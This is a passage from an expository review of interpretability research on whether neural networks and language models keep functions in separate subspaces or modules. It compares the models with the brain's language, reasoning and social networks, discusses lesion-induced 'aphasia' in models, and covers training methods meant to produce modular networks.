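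For vision, they redrew 100 photographs in each of 100 artistic styles, giving 10,000 test images, and looked for separate subspaces for content and style. In the image model Swin-Base, an image's neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 16 times as often as its neighbours in the content subspace. The ratio was 7.2 when Q was a rotation and 1.1 when Q could only reorder units. Most other models showed a similar pattern, but the separation was weak in the ResNet family.

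In language models, they looked for one subspace that captures meaning and another that captures syntax, the grammatical structure of a sentence. They scored each subspace on how much better it was than the other at finding its own kind of match, where 0 means no advantage and 1 means a complete one. In Pythia-410M, the syntax score rose from 0.33 with reordered units to 0.85 with a rotation and 0.94 with a linear map. The meaning score rose from 0.16 with reordered units to 0.67 with a rotation, and was about the same, 0.66, with a linear map.

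Shared words may explain part of the language result. The researchers acknowledge that paraphrases often use the same words. Two of their example sentences with matching syntax, "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" and "Dolphins navigate through echoes in their brains when hunting", also share "through", "their" and "when". But they report that such overlap was small across the whole dataset.

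Retrieval shows that a linear map can separate information about content and style, or meaning and syntax, in the activations, but not that the models use these subspaces. In the motion and colour networks, a single direction predicted the strength of the motion fairly well, with an R² of 0.77, yet removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues note that the missing test is to remove the content subspace and see whether the model loses the ability to recognise objects but can still judge texture.

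### How much freedom a map may have

A flexible enough map could create a separation that is not in the network itself. For a network of 256 units, a rotation has 32,640 adjustable angles, and a general linear map has 65,536 adjustable numbers. If fitted to only a few examples, either could separate almost any two sets of labels.

Testing on new trials guards against this, and Saha and colleagues added several controls. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261. When the researchers shuffled the correct answers before fitting the map, the index fell to 0.010. Random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009, but this control is weaker because an unfitted map is unlikely to separate anything. Shuffling the labels also removed the separation between content and style in Swin-Base. As expected, the method failed to separate an image's content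 from its category, because the content determines the category.

These controls make it unlikely that flexibility alone produced the results. But none of the controls used an untrained network, where content and style might also be partly separable, so they don't show that training produced the separation in the vision and language models. In the recurrent networks, the search also kept the version of the map that gave the strongest selective effects at any point in the search, so the index is closer to the best separation available than to a typical one.

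Stretching also needs a limit. The *condition number* of a map is its greatest stretch divided by its smallest. It is 1 for a rotation and 3 for the map that separates the two directions that start 37 degrees apart. In some of the vision experiments it reached about 10,000. In two dimensions, separating two directions would take that much stretching only if they were about a hundredth of a degree apart, so close that a little noise would hide the difference. Saha and colleagues found separation over a wide range of condition numbers, so their results don't depend on such extreme maps.

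Linear maps are allowed but arbitrary ones are not because the next layer's weights can compensate for an invertible linear map Q. If that layer multiplies the activations h by a matrix W, then Wh = (WQ⁻¹)(Qh), so it could produce the same result from the transformed activations Qh with weights WQ⁻¹. Changing the weights can't always compensate for a nonlinear map, which might also carry out the computation that a researcher then attributes to the network.

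Functions that are perfectly linearly separated at one step can still interfere afterwards, because each unit then applies its own nonlinearity. Suppose the two units that hold (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 each apply tanh. If a is 1 and b is 0, the same linear readout then gives 0.86 for a. If b is also 1, it gives 0.63, although a has not changed. The ablations in the networks trained on Yang's tasks would probably miss this interference, because each trial involved only one task.

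## Whether language models divide labour as the brain does

Saha and colleagues could separate two functions in a small network because they had chosen the functions in advance. A large language model has far more functions, and nobody has a list of those it might keep separate. The human brain provides some candidates, because it appears to use largely separate sets of regions for language, formal reasoning, understanding other people's minds and understanding physical events. Since 2024, several teams have looked for the same division inside language models. Their results conflict, partly because the teams used different methods to choose which units to test.

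### Four networks in the brain

Neuroscientists find these regions with a *functional localizer*, a pair of contrasting tasks. To locate the language network, they scan people reading sentences and then lists of made-up words. Visual areas respond to both, so subtracting the second scan from the first largely removes them and leaves the regions that respond to language. To locate the theory of mind network, which is used for thinking about other minds, they compare stories about someone with a false belief with stories about a photograph that no longer matches the scene. Both involve outdated information, but only the first requires reasoning about a person. They locate the *multiple demand network*, which also handles logic and computer code, by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. A fourth network responds when people judge physical events, such as whether an object will fall.

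Researchers run the localizer on each person separately because a network's exact location varies from person to person. This also makes the method attractive for AI, since a unit in one model has no obvious counterpart in another.

The language network responds to both grammar and word meanings, whether people read or listen, and it looks similar across languages. It does not respond in this way to arithmetic, music or code. Studies of brain damage, as well as brain scans, support this separation between language and other abilities. Some neuroscientists still dispute this picture. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) cite critics who think it relies too heavily on which regions respond in a scanner, and others who question whether the form of language can be separated from its use.

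In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues applied the same division to language models. Formal competence includes using correct word endings, subject-verb agreement and choosing a word with the right meaning. Functional competence also requires reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. In humans, formal competence corresponds to the language network, while functional competence draws on several other networks.

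The models of the time wrote fluently but reasoned poorly, and Mahowald and colleagues suggested that they might do better if they kept language and reasoning separate, as the brain does. Engineers could build in the separation, or it could emerge in training. Models no longer reason so poorly, but they may have improved with or without developing this separation, and researchers can find out which only by looking inside them.

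### Units that respond to language

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran the language localizer on 18 models. They gave each model sentences and lists of made-up words, and selected the units whose activations differed most reliably between the two. Zeroing these units damaged the models' language more than zeroing the same number of randomly chosen units. The selected units also predicted brain recordings better than random units did.

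EPFL's announcement, *New preprint* (2025), said the team had also found units mirroring the theory of mind and multiple demand networks. The evidence for these units was much weaker, and later papers describe it as preliminary or mixed.

Hanna and colleagues object that outlier units may explain the result for language. Language models contain a few units with activations up to 20 times as large as those of other units in the same layer. Suppose an ordinary unit averages 1 on sentences and 0.5 on made-up words, while an outlier averages 20 and 19. The outlier shows the larger difference, although its activation is nearly the same for both, and setting it to zero changes the model's state enormously. Even storing such units with less numerical precision can ruin a model. Comparison with random units doesn't rule out this explanation, because a random sample would rarely include the outliers.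 However, AlKhamissi's team ranked units by the statistical significance of the difference, which also depends on how much each unit varies, so it isn't clear how many outliers would rank highly.

### Circuits for grammar and circuits for facts

In March 2025, Hanna and colleagues looked for the circuits behind ten tasks in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five of the tasks were formal, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", and five were functional, such as naming a country's capital or tracking which object is in which box. If the models had something like a language network, the circuits for the formal tasks should overlap heavily with one another and very little with those for the functional tasks.

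To test whether each circuit could do its task alone, the researchers ran the model on the original sentence but replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from an altered one, such as "The key on the cabinet". The circuit's *faithfulness* is

F = (m_C − m_0)/(m − m_0)

where m is the full model's performance, m_C is the performance with only the circuit intact, and m_0 is the performance when the whole model runs on the altered sentence. Suppose performance is the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is", and that m is 0.8 and m_0 is −0.8. A circuit that scores 0.56 then has a faithfulness of 1.36/1.6, or 0.85. For every task, the researchers took the smallest circuit that reached this level. On average, the circuit for subject-verb agreement used 0.71% of a model's connections, and the largest used about 3%.

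They compared circuits in two ways. *Overlap* is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. *Cross-task faithfulness* measures how well one task's circuit performs another task. The table gives the median for each kind of pair:

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
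| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

The overlap figures give little support to the idea of a language network. Two formal tasks shared hardly more connections than a formal and a functional task did. Large overlaps appeared only between closely related tasks, such as naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital, whose overlap was 0.43.

Circuits for symbolic arithmetic and for repeating a random token overlapped with the formal circuits by 0.09 on average, nearly as much as the functional circuits did, so posing the functional tasks in words is unlikely to be the only reason for their overlap. Much of the shared part was feed-forward blocks from all depths of the model, which every circuit included. Leaving out this shared part lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

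Cross-task faithfulness gave a different result. A formal circuit typically recovered only 11% of the model's performance on another formal task, but when the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own group. The grouping was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or from single units. The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally. If two circuits share only a few connections, but those connections account for most of each circuit's performance, their overlap is low and each can still partly do the other's task.

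### A localizer for mathematics that damages social reasoning

In August 2025, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues returned to the localizer in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, with discouraging results. They tested 11 language models and 5 models that also take images, ranging from 3 to 90 billion parameters. They used ten false-belief stories and ten false-photograph stories to find units for social reasoning, and hard and easy sums to find units for mathematics. They then set the top 1% of units to zero and measured accuracy on three tests of social reasoning and three of mathematics and related problems. For comparison, they did the same with the lowest-ranked units and with 15 random sets.

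Removing the top-ranked units did not do significantly more damage than both kinds of control on any of the six tests. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, removing the lowest-ranked units did the most damage. On all three tests of social reasoning, removing the units picked by the mathematics localizer did more damage than removing those picked by the social one.

Twenty short stories are a small basis for choosing units, and the arithmetic covered only addition and subtraction. Jamaa and colleagues used only the layers' outputs, and they suggest using broader sets of stimuli and examining activations inside each layer. Still, the top units failed in the kind of comparison that had earlier seemed to support the language units, and one comparison gave the opposite of the expected result.

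### Forty-six tasks in six models

The strongest evidence for a brain-like division came a year later. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters using 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning, 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. The researchers chose units by their estimated effect on the model's answer instead of by their response to the tasks.

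Measuring these effects directly would require a separate run for every unit, and even the smallest of the six models has 1.3 million units in its feed-forward blocks. *Attribution patching* estimates them all together. The researcher runs the model on two versions of a problem that have different answers, such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table". Each unit then gets the score

(z_original − z_alternative) × g

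where the z's are its activations on the two versions. The gradient, g, is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes as the unit's activation changes. Suppose a unit's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and raising it by 1 raises the margin of "are" over "is" by 0.2. Its score is 2 × 0.2, or 0.4. A unit that goes from 5 to 1 but doesn't affect the margin scores zero, however selective it is.

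The method is approximate because it assumes that the output changes linearly with each unit's activation. If the output is the tanh of a unit's activation, lowering the activation from 3 to 0 lowers the output by 0.995, but the gradient at 3 predicts a drop of only 0.03. Hanna and colleagues reduced this error by calculating the gradient at several points between the two inputs. Han and colleagues used the basic version, then tested the selected units by ablating them.

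For each task, the researchers took the top 0.1% of units. The overlap between two tasks averaged 12.9% within an area and 3.0% between areas, and it was higher within areas in all six models. When the researchers sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four areas.

In a model with N units, two random sets of 0.001N units share 0.000001N on average and together contain about 0.002N different units, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.05%. In the smallest model, each set has 1,311 units, of which about one would be shared by chance. An overlap of 3.0% means about 76 shared units, and 12.9% means about 300. Two tasks from different areas therefore share about 60 times as many units as random sets would, while two tasks from the same area still don't share more than three quarters of their top units. Tasks overlap more within an area than across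 areas, but no area is a single block of units that serves every task.

To test whether the units matter, Han and colleagues took the top units for one task and changed them while the model did another. They replaced each activation with its value on the other version of the second problem. The average falls in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Source of the changed units | On other tasks in the same area | On tasks in other areas |
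|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 25.9 | 2.5 |

This is a clear double dissociation between language and formal reasoning. Disabling language units did almost no harm outside their own area. The overall figure of 25.9 points is less representative, because formal reasoning supplies 380 of the 580 within-area pairs, and many of those pair closely related tasks, such as the same kind of sum in digits and in words. Weighting each area equally gives an average of 19.1 points. The difference was not statistically significant for social reasoning, so the evidence for a separate system there is weak.

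How far accuracy falls also depends on the kind of ablation. Using values from the other version of a problem removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models, replacing the units' activations with their averages lowered accuracy by 6.2 points instead of 19.6 within language, and by 1.8 instead of 14.9 within physical reasoning. Damage within an area still exceeded damage across areas in all four, both with averages and with zero ablation.

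### Similar wording or similar computation

Tasks in the same area also use similar wording. Physical problems mention objects and materials, and social problems mention people and feelings, so units that merely track the topic might produce the same pattern. To test this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts and checked how well the groups matched the four areas, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping by overlap between units had scored 0.78. Grouping by the prompts' meaning scored at most 0.39, using a model trained to judge whether sentences are similar, and grouping by a simple comparison of vocabulary scored 0.12.

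They also found that belonging to the same area predicts overlap even after controlling for how similar the prompts are, with each of the four measures of similarity they tried. The estimated effect was between 0.38 and 0.47 of a standard deviation with the three cruder measures, but 0.14 with the sentence model. Similarity of meaning therefore seems to account for a good part of the overlap, though not all of it.

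Another control used GPT-2, which handled the language tasks but failed the reasoning tasks. The same method found a division between language and everything else, but no clear division among the three kinds of reasoning. If wording alone produced the division among kinds of reasoning, GPT-2 should have shown it more clearly. However, GPT-2 mostly preferred the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem. This limits what the comparison can show, because attribution patching relies on a contrast between the versions.

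These controls compare prompts but not answers. The researchers measured attribution at the last position before the answer, and the form of the answer often varies with the area. Sums end in numbers, and questions about feelings often end in words for emotions. Some of the shared units might therefore help produce a type of word rather than carry out a type of reasoning. A useful test would check whether the units for social and physical problems still differ when the answers to both are "yes" or "no".

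It is also uncertain whether the four areas match the brain's networks task by task. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to areas based on what neuroscientists know about each network in general, and they note that nobody has tested many of these tasks in a brain scanner.

If the division is real, modules can arise without the pressure to save energy that may have favoured them in the brain. Han and colleagues suggest that interference causes the division. A passage from a detective novel may require deduction, guesses about motives and an understanding of how a bullet travels, all at once. If the same units handled all three, the signals would interfere with each other, and learning more about one could overwrite what the model knew about another. This explanation is plausible, but the study examined only models that had already been trained. Testing it would require training models under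 different amounts of interference.

### Why the studies disagree

Localizers and attribution patching can select different units. Suppose a network's output is g × a, where g switches a calculation on and a carries its result. If g is 1 during arithmetic and 0 otherwise, a localizer that compares arithmetic with another task will select g, but it may miss a if the average value of a is the same in both tasks. Attribution patching that compares, for example, 86 + 15 with 86 + 16 will select a, whose value differs between the two sums, but will give g a score of zero because g is 1 in both. A localizer also selects units that respond to a task but have no effect on the answer.

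This probably explains part of the difference between Jamaa's results and Han's, but their experiments differed in other ways too. Jamaa and colleagues set coordinates of the layers' outputs to zero and scored the models' written answers on broad benchmarks. Han and colleagues changed units inside the feed-forward blocks, mostly to naturally occurring values, and scored closely matched pairs of problems. Zeroing 1% of a layer's outputs can disrupt a model in ways that have little to do with the task, which would hide any difference between well-chosen and badly chosen units.

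In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues used a localizer to find the units in seven models that respond most to each of 67 features of English grammar. Units chosen this way did affect performance, and different kinds of agreement shared many of them. Perhaps the method worked better here than for arithmetic because each contrast isolated a single rule, whereas hard and easy sums differ in many ways.

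The results of Han and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues are harder to reconcile, since both teams chose parts of the model by estimated effect. In Han's study, the parts chosen for one language task overlapped by 9.9% with those for other language tasks and by 1.0% with those for non-language tasks, while Hanna's team found almost no such difference. The choice of tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Hanna's five formal tasks were more varied, whereas five of Han's eight language tasks test agreement, three of them between a noun and a word such as "this" or "those". Kryvosheieva's result suggests that agreement tasks should share units.

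The size of the selected sets also matters. When Han and colleagues widened their selection from the top 0.1% of units to the top 5%, the ratio of overlap within an area to overlap across areas fell from about four to 1.4. Hanna's circuits had to include everything needed for 85% of performance, and those built from single units took up far more than 0.1% of the model. Small specialised groups could go undetected in sets that large.

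Han's models were also much larger and had further training to follow instructions. No one has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear whether larger models are more modular or the newer method is better at detecting modules. It is also unclear why social reasoning gave the weakest results in Han's study. All these studies compared units or connections, so they would miss functions that a model keeps in separate subspaces of the same units.

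### Artificial aphasia

Researchers can also damage a model without choosing units for a particular function and see how its language breaks down. *Aphasia* is a loss of language caused by brain damage. Patients with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and leave out grammatical words, while patients with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. If models organise language as the brain does, damage to different parts of a model might produce patterns like these.

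In May 2026, Roll, Kries and colleagues, in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, tested this on five models of about a billion parameters. In each experiment they set between a quarter and all of the weights to zero in one of the seven weight matrices of a single layer. They collected 112,426 outputs, and another language model marked each for symptoms from a clinical checklist adapted to text. It marked 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded speech, in the same way. Patients had produced 5,000 of these. Some of the differences were large:

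| Symptom | AphasiaBank texts | Outputs of models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Failure to find words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Symptoms also combined differently in the models' outputs than in the human texts. In a smaller set of texts that speech therapists had marked, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in the human texts, but only three did in the models' outputs. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted a classical type of aphasia, but none of the 255 model outputs did.

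The models' breakdowns did, however, depend on which part was damaged. Damage to feed-forward blocks made the text vaguer and more formulaic, while damage to attention affected fluency and word forms somewhat more. Damage to early layers mainly disrupted grammar and meaning, and damage in the last 30% of layers had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues conclude that the familiar types of aphasia reflect how the human brain happens to be organised rather than the structure of language itself.

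The loops may partly come from the way the models generated text. They always used the most likely next token, which makes small models more likely to repeat text. When the researchers used random sampling with some of the models instead, the contrast between attention and feed-forward damage remained, but which symptoms occurred together depended on the sampling setting.

Three other studies from 2026 report more similarity. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (February), Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues added noise to LLaVA, a 13-billion-parameter model that takes images, and gave it the same picture-naming and sentence-completion tests as stroke patients. They used the patients' data to fit a formula that predicts which brain regions are damaged, based on the mix of errors a person makes. They then applied the formula to the model's errors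 and compared the predicted damage with the scans of the five patients whose errors were most similar. The prediction matched these scans better than those of five random patients in 67% of conditions for naming and 68% for sentence completion. The improvement was small, and for naming the correlation rose by 0.013 on average.

The comparison provides little evidence about the model, because it should also work with a mix of errors invented by hand. The formula would predict the damage typical of patients who make such errors, and the five closest patients would be among them. Their scans should therefore fit the prediction better than those of random patients. The study shows that patients' errors carry information about their brain damage, and that a damaged model's errors can fall within the human range.

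*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for damage that gives a language model a chosen type of aphasia. The researchers trained a classifier on patients' speech and garbled model output. They then used it to look for sets of attention heads whose removal made a model retell Cinderella, or explain how to make a sandwich, as a patient with that aphasia would. They succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts across 11 models.

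But which heads were damaged had little to do with the type of aphasia. The sets of heads damaged to produce Broca-like and Wernicke-like speech typically shared 54% of the heads in the smaller set, three times as many as expected by chance. On new prompts, the damaged models showed the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers. A search over many combinations of heads can find one that gives the desired result on a single story, much as damaging enough copies of a network will produce some that look like a double dissociation.

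Adding a direction to the activations of an undamaged model worked better. The direction was the average activation for patients' transcripts minus the average for healthy speakers'. On new prompts, at least one of two experts recognised the intended type in about 64% of the answers that weren't garbled. So the models represent the difference between the two kinds of speech, which is unsurprising if they can imitate many styles. But they don't necessarily have separate parts whose loss would cause each kind.

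Many psychologists think that people name a picture in two stages, first choosing a word by its meaning and then assembling its sounds. LLaVA has competition between words but no stage that assembles sounds, since it produces tokens. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, published in November, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues used this difference to predict that a noisy LLaVA would make errors of meaning on the same pictures as aphasic patients, but not errors of sound, such as "mat" for "cat".

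They compared about 37 million of the model's attempts with the answers of 88 patients on 175 pictures. The model's and patients' rates for individual pictures correlated at 0.32 for semantic errors, such as "dog" for "cat", and at 0.50 for correct answers. The correlations were 0.11 for words that only sounded similar and 0.08 for unrecognisable made-up words, neither distinguishable from zero. Rarity doesn't explain the weak correlation for sound-alike errors, because patients made them more than twice as often as semantic errors.

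The positive correlations could have a simpler cause than a shared way of choosing words. "Stethoscope" and "microscope" were hard for both the patients and the model, perhaps just because both had encountered these words less often. The theory also fits less neatly with the correlation of 0.35 for made-up words that did resemble the target, since these too are errors of sound, though Yang and colleagues had made no firm prediction about them. Even so, the experiment tests a theory of human speech on a system that nobody built to fit it, whereas earlier computer models of naming were designed with the two stages.

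## Training models to be modular

Engineers could train language models to keep their functions in separate modules, whether or not ordinary training already produces such modules. Several attempts borrow from biologists' explanations of why living things have modules, though some of these explanations have no counterpart in neural network training.

### Wiring, changing goals and energy

An animal has to grow and maintain the connections between its nerve cells and spend energy sending signals along them. Longer connections use more resources and cause delays. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested whether pressure to limit wiring could produce modules on its own. They simulated the evolution of small networks that received eight pixels and had to report whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and right halves. In one set of 50 runs,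 networks reproduced according to their accuracy alone. In another, selection also favored short wiring, but only a quarter of the time.

After 25,000 generations, the modularity measure Q was 0.42 with the wiring cost and 0.18 without it. The left and right pixels fed into different modules in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none of the others. The modular networks were also slightly more accurate. When the task changed from finding patterns on both sides to finding one on either side, they typically needed 3 generations to adapt, compared with 65 for the others.

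Many networks can solve the task perfectly, and most of them are not modular, so selecting for accuracy alone does not favour modular ones. But the accurate networks with the least wiring are modular. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that penalising wiring also leads networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy.

Ordinary training doesn't penalise long connections, because the network defines no distance between units. Engineers often penalise large weights, but Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) point out in *Seeing is Believing* that the usual penalties stay the same when two units in a layer swap places.

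Changing goals can also produce modules. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved logic circuits and changed the goal every 20 generations. Each new goal combined the same sub-goals differently. In the pixel task, the goal would alternate between "both sides" and "either side", and a network with a separate detector for each side would have to change only its last step. According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, networks evolved this way had a module for each sub-goal, whereas under a constant goal even a modular network soon lost its modules. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) uses a simplified mathematical model to explain why changing goals can also speed up evolution. Clune and colleagues doubt that many natural environments change in the right way or often enough to produce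 modules.

A language model's main training goal, predicting the next token, stays the same throughout training, and so, usually, does its mix of many kinds of text. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* offers a rival theory that fits this situation better. The same genes must produce different patterns of activity in different parts of a body, and modules let an organism gain a new pattern without disrupting the old ones. A model that uses one set of weights for many kinds of text has a similar problem with interference, which Han and colleagues suggested caused the division they found.

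A brain can also save energy by leaving parts inactive when it doesn't need them. Mixture-of-experts models save computation in a similar way, by running only some of their experts for each token. But engineers decide in advance how many experts run for each token, so running an expert takes the same amount of computation whether or not it specialises.

### Charging a network for its wiring

Liu and colleagues add the missing cost in a method they call brain-inspired modular training. They first give every unit a position. Each layer is a row of evenly spaced units, and the distance d between two connected units is the sideways distance plus the gap between their rows. Training then minimises

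prediction error + λ Σ d|w|

where w is the weight of a connection and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A similar term covers the units' biases, the constants they add to their inputs.

Suppose two units are 1.5 apart in one row, and two more lie directly above them, 0.5 higher. The lower left unit connects to the upper right one with a weight of 0.8, and the lower right unit connects to the upper left one with a weight of 0.4. Both connections have a length of 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, so the sum of length times weight is 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.4. Reducing either weight by 0.1 would lower the sum by 0.2, compared with 0.05 for a connection that ran straight up. A long connection therefore has to contribute more to the network's accuracy than a short one to survive training.

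Every so often, the method also swaps units within a row if this shortens the wiring. If the two upper units trade places and keep their connections, both connections run straight up and the sum falls to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The swap doesn't change what the network computes. Gradual changes to the weights could easily miss this improvement, because they would have to weaken useful connections before new ones could replace them. Testing every arrangement would take too long, so the method tries swaps only for the units with the largest total weights.

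The resulting networks are sparse enough to understand from a diagram. One network trained to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, which share no inputs, split into two separate parts. Accuracy stayed at 100% on three small classification tasks and fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on handwritten digits. On three sets of formulas, the error rose by a factor of 1.3 to 11 but remained small.

It is less clear how much the distances matter. Clune and colleagues also got modules when they penalized only the number of connections. However, in Liu's comparison, which used a single small problem, an ordinary penalty on weights produced a network that was sparse but not modular.

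Visible modules don't always have separate functions. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 developed three parallel groups of units, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the groups to voters, but if each voter were reliable, the remaining two should still produce the right answer. Each group seems to supply part of a single answer, so a researcher could identify all three and still be unable to remove one without harming accuracy.

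Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, extended the method to agents that learn by trial and error to move through small grids. Each agent's network had two hidden layers of 32 units. They replaced the penalty with a logarithmic one, which favours a few large weights over many small ones. Ignoring distance, the penalty is 2 × log 2, or 1.39, for two weights of 1 and log 3, or 1.10, for a single weight of 2.

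The networks developed a separate module for each axis of movement, such as left-right and up-down. The researchers wrote an algorithm to find the modules, and checked what each module did by changing its weights. When the agent had to choose between two keys, both modules continued to use the identity of the correct key, since both needed it.

The agents' success rate fell moderately as the penalty grew. In the tasks with moving obstacles, the more heavily penalised networks also relied more on the position of the goal and less on the obstacles. The penalty therefore made the networks easier to interpret partly by changing what they did, in this case by making them less responsive to hazards.

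### Assigning functions in advance

With a wiring cost, training determines what each module does. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) instead chose the functions beforehand. They took language models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters and made four copies of every layer, one for each expert. The language, logic and social experts correspond to the brain's language, multiple demand and theory of mind networks. The world expert corresponds to the *default mode network*, which is active when people remember, imagine or follow a long story. At each layer, a router sends each token to one expert.

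The researchers first trained the experts on 3,055 worked examples, in which GPT-4o had assigned nearly every sentence of reasoning to one of the four experts. They then froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples. Finally, they trained the whole model on 939,000 examples without these labels. The experts largely kept their roles, although nothing in this last stage required them to.

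Removing the logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on two sets of maths problems, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. The complete models matched or outperformed comparable models whose experts had no assigned roles. These results are good evidence that a small amount of labelled data can give experts lasting and useful roles.

The roles were not exclusive, though. Removing the language expert damaged performance on every test. In an earlier version, removing the world expert also hurt some social tasks. When AlKhamissi and colleagues applied localizers from neuroscience, the language localizer picked out the language expert in early layers but the world expert in later ones. The theory of mind localizer was poor at finding the social expert, perhaps because it used only ten pairs of stories.

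In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) divide a model by type of computation instead of by subject. They split the residual stream into two parts that add up to the usual total. Attention writes only to the token stream, which starts with the identities of the words, and feed-forward blocks write only to the context stream, which starts at zero. They can also restrict how attention heads mix information, which makes it easier to see what passes between the heads.

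The test model had fewer than 30 million parameters and was trained on school materials. Limiting the exchange between attention heads raised the loss (the prediction error) by 2.5%, and keeping the heads and their matching feed-forward channels fully separate raised it by about 8%. But the baseline for these figures already had two streams. In another comparison, splitting the stream had itself raised the loss by about 3%, so the total increase over an ordinary transformer is probably larger than these figures.

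Removing the token stream raised the loss by 36%, and removing the context stream raised it by 9.5%. Kerce and Fox take this to confirm that the streams have separate functions. The result shows that both streams matter, but a model that loses word identities would do badly under almost any design. To show separate functions, they would need a double dissociation.

### Competition between modules

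Engineers can also push a network towards modules without specifying what the modules should do. The most direct way is to penalise connections between groups of units chosen in advance. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) report in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* that this separates the groups' weights (structural modularity) but reduces accuracy, and doesn't reliably give the groups more distinct roles (functional modularity) than groups in ordinary networks have.

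Rossigneux and Haroun divide a layer of an image classifier into modules that compete for images, rather than targeting the weights directly. They keep only the module that responds most strongly to each image. An extra term in the training objective encourages one module to win each image clearly and all modules to win equally often. The term equals the average uncertainty about which module handles a given image, minus the uncertainty when all images are pooled.

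With two modules, the uncertainty is 0.69 when the choice between them is even and 0 when it is certain. If every image activates both modules equally, the term is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. If every image activates only the first module, the term is 0 − 0 = 0. If half the images activate only the first module and half activate only the second, the term is 0 − 0.69 = −0.69. Training lowers this term, so it favours the last case.

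On 100 classes of photographs, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance, although the extra term did not use the content of the images. When all the modules were instead kept active during training, they also specialised but came to depend on one another. A developer who wants to remove a module therefore needs the modules to be specialised and the remaining ones to work without it.

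The largest models in this line of work are language models. In *CORTEX*, Meng, Tang and Wong (2026) trained models of up to 32 billion parameters on text labelled by domain, such as law or mathematics. For each small group of weights, their method compares the changes that training on each domain would make. If the changes are similar, the group goes mainly to a shared module. If one domain would produce a large change that the others would not, the group goes mainly to that domain's module. The models remained competitive on ordinary text and formed identifiable modules. But a group of weights can belong to several modules to different degrees, so the boundaries between modules are less sharp than those between experts.

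### Experts with many unrelated jobs

Mixture-of-experts models already have separate parts, and people have often assumed that each expert handles one subject, such as medicine. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) tested this on gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B. For each expert, the researchers found the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted descriptions of those features into about 50 topics. If an expert handled a single subject, all 20 would fall in one topic. They fell in an average of 11.3 topics in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for random assignment. So the experts are somewhat coherent, but far from specialized in one subject.

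One likely reason is that unrelated subjects rarely come up together and so interfere little, as with superposition in units. Another is that engineers train the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router has to divide each subject among many experts. This may matter less for OLMoE, whose batches of 4 million tokens could cover many subjects.

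An expert's activity can still be informative if its description covers everything the expert does. Lasy and colleagues gave a language model such descriptions and asked it to predict when each expert in gpt-oss-20b would be active. The model scored 0.49 with these descriptions and 0.30 with descriptions based on individual tokens. Even the higher score is too low for a safety monitor to rely on.

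### Removing an ability from a large model

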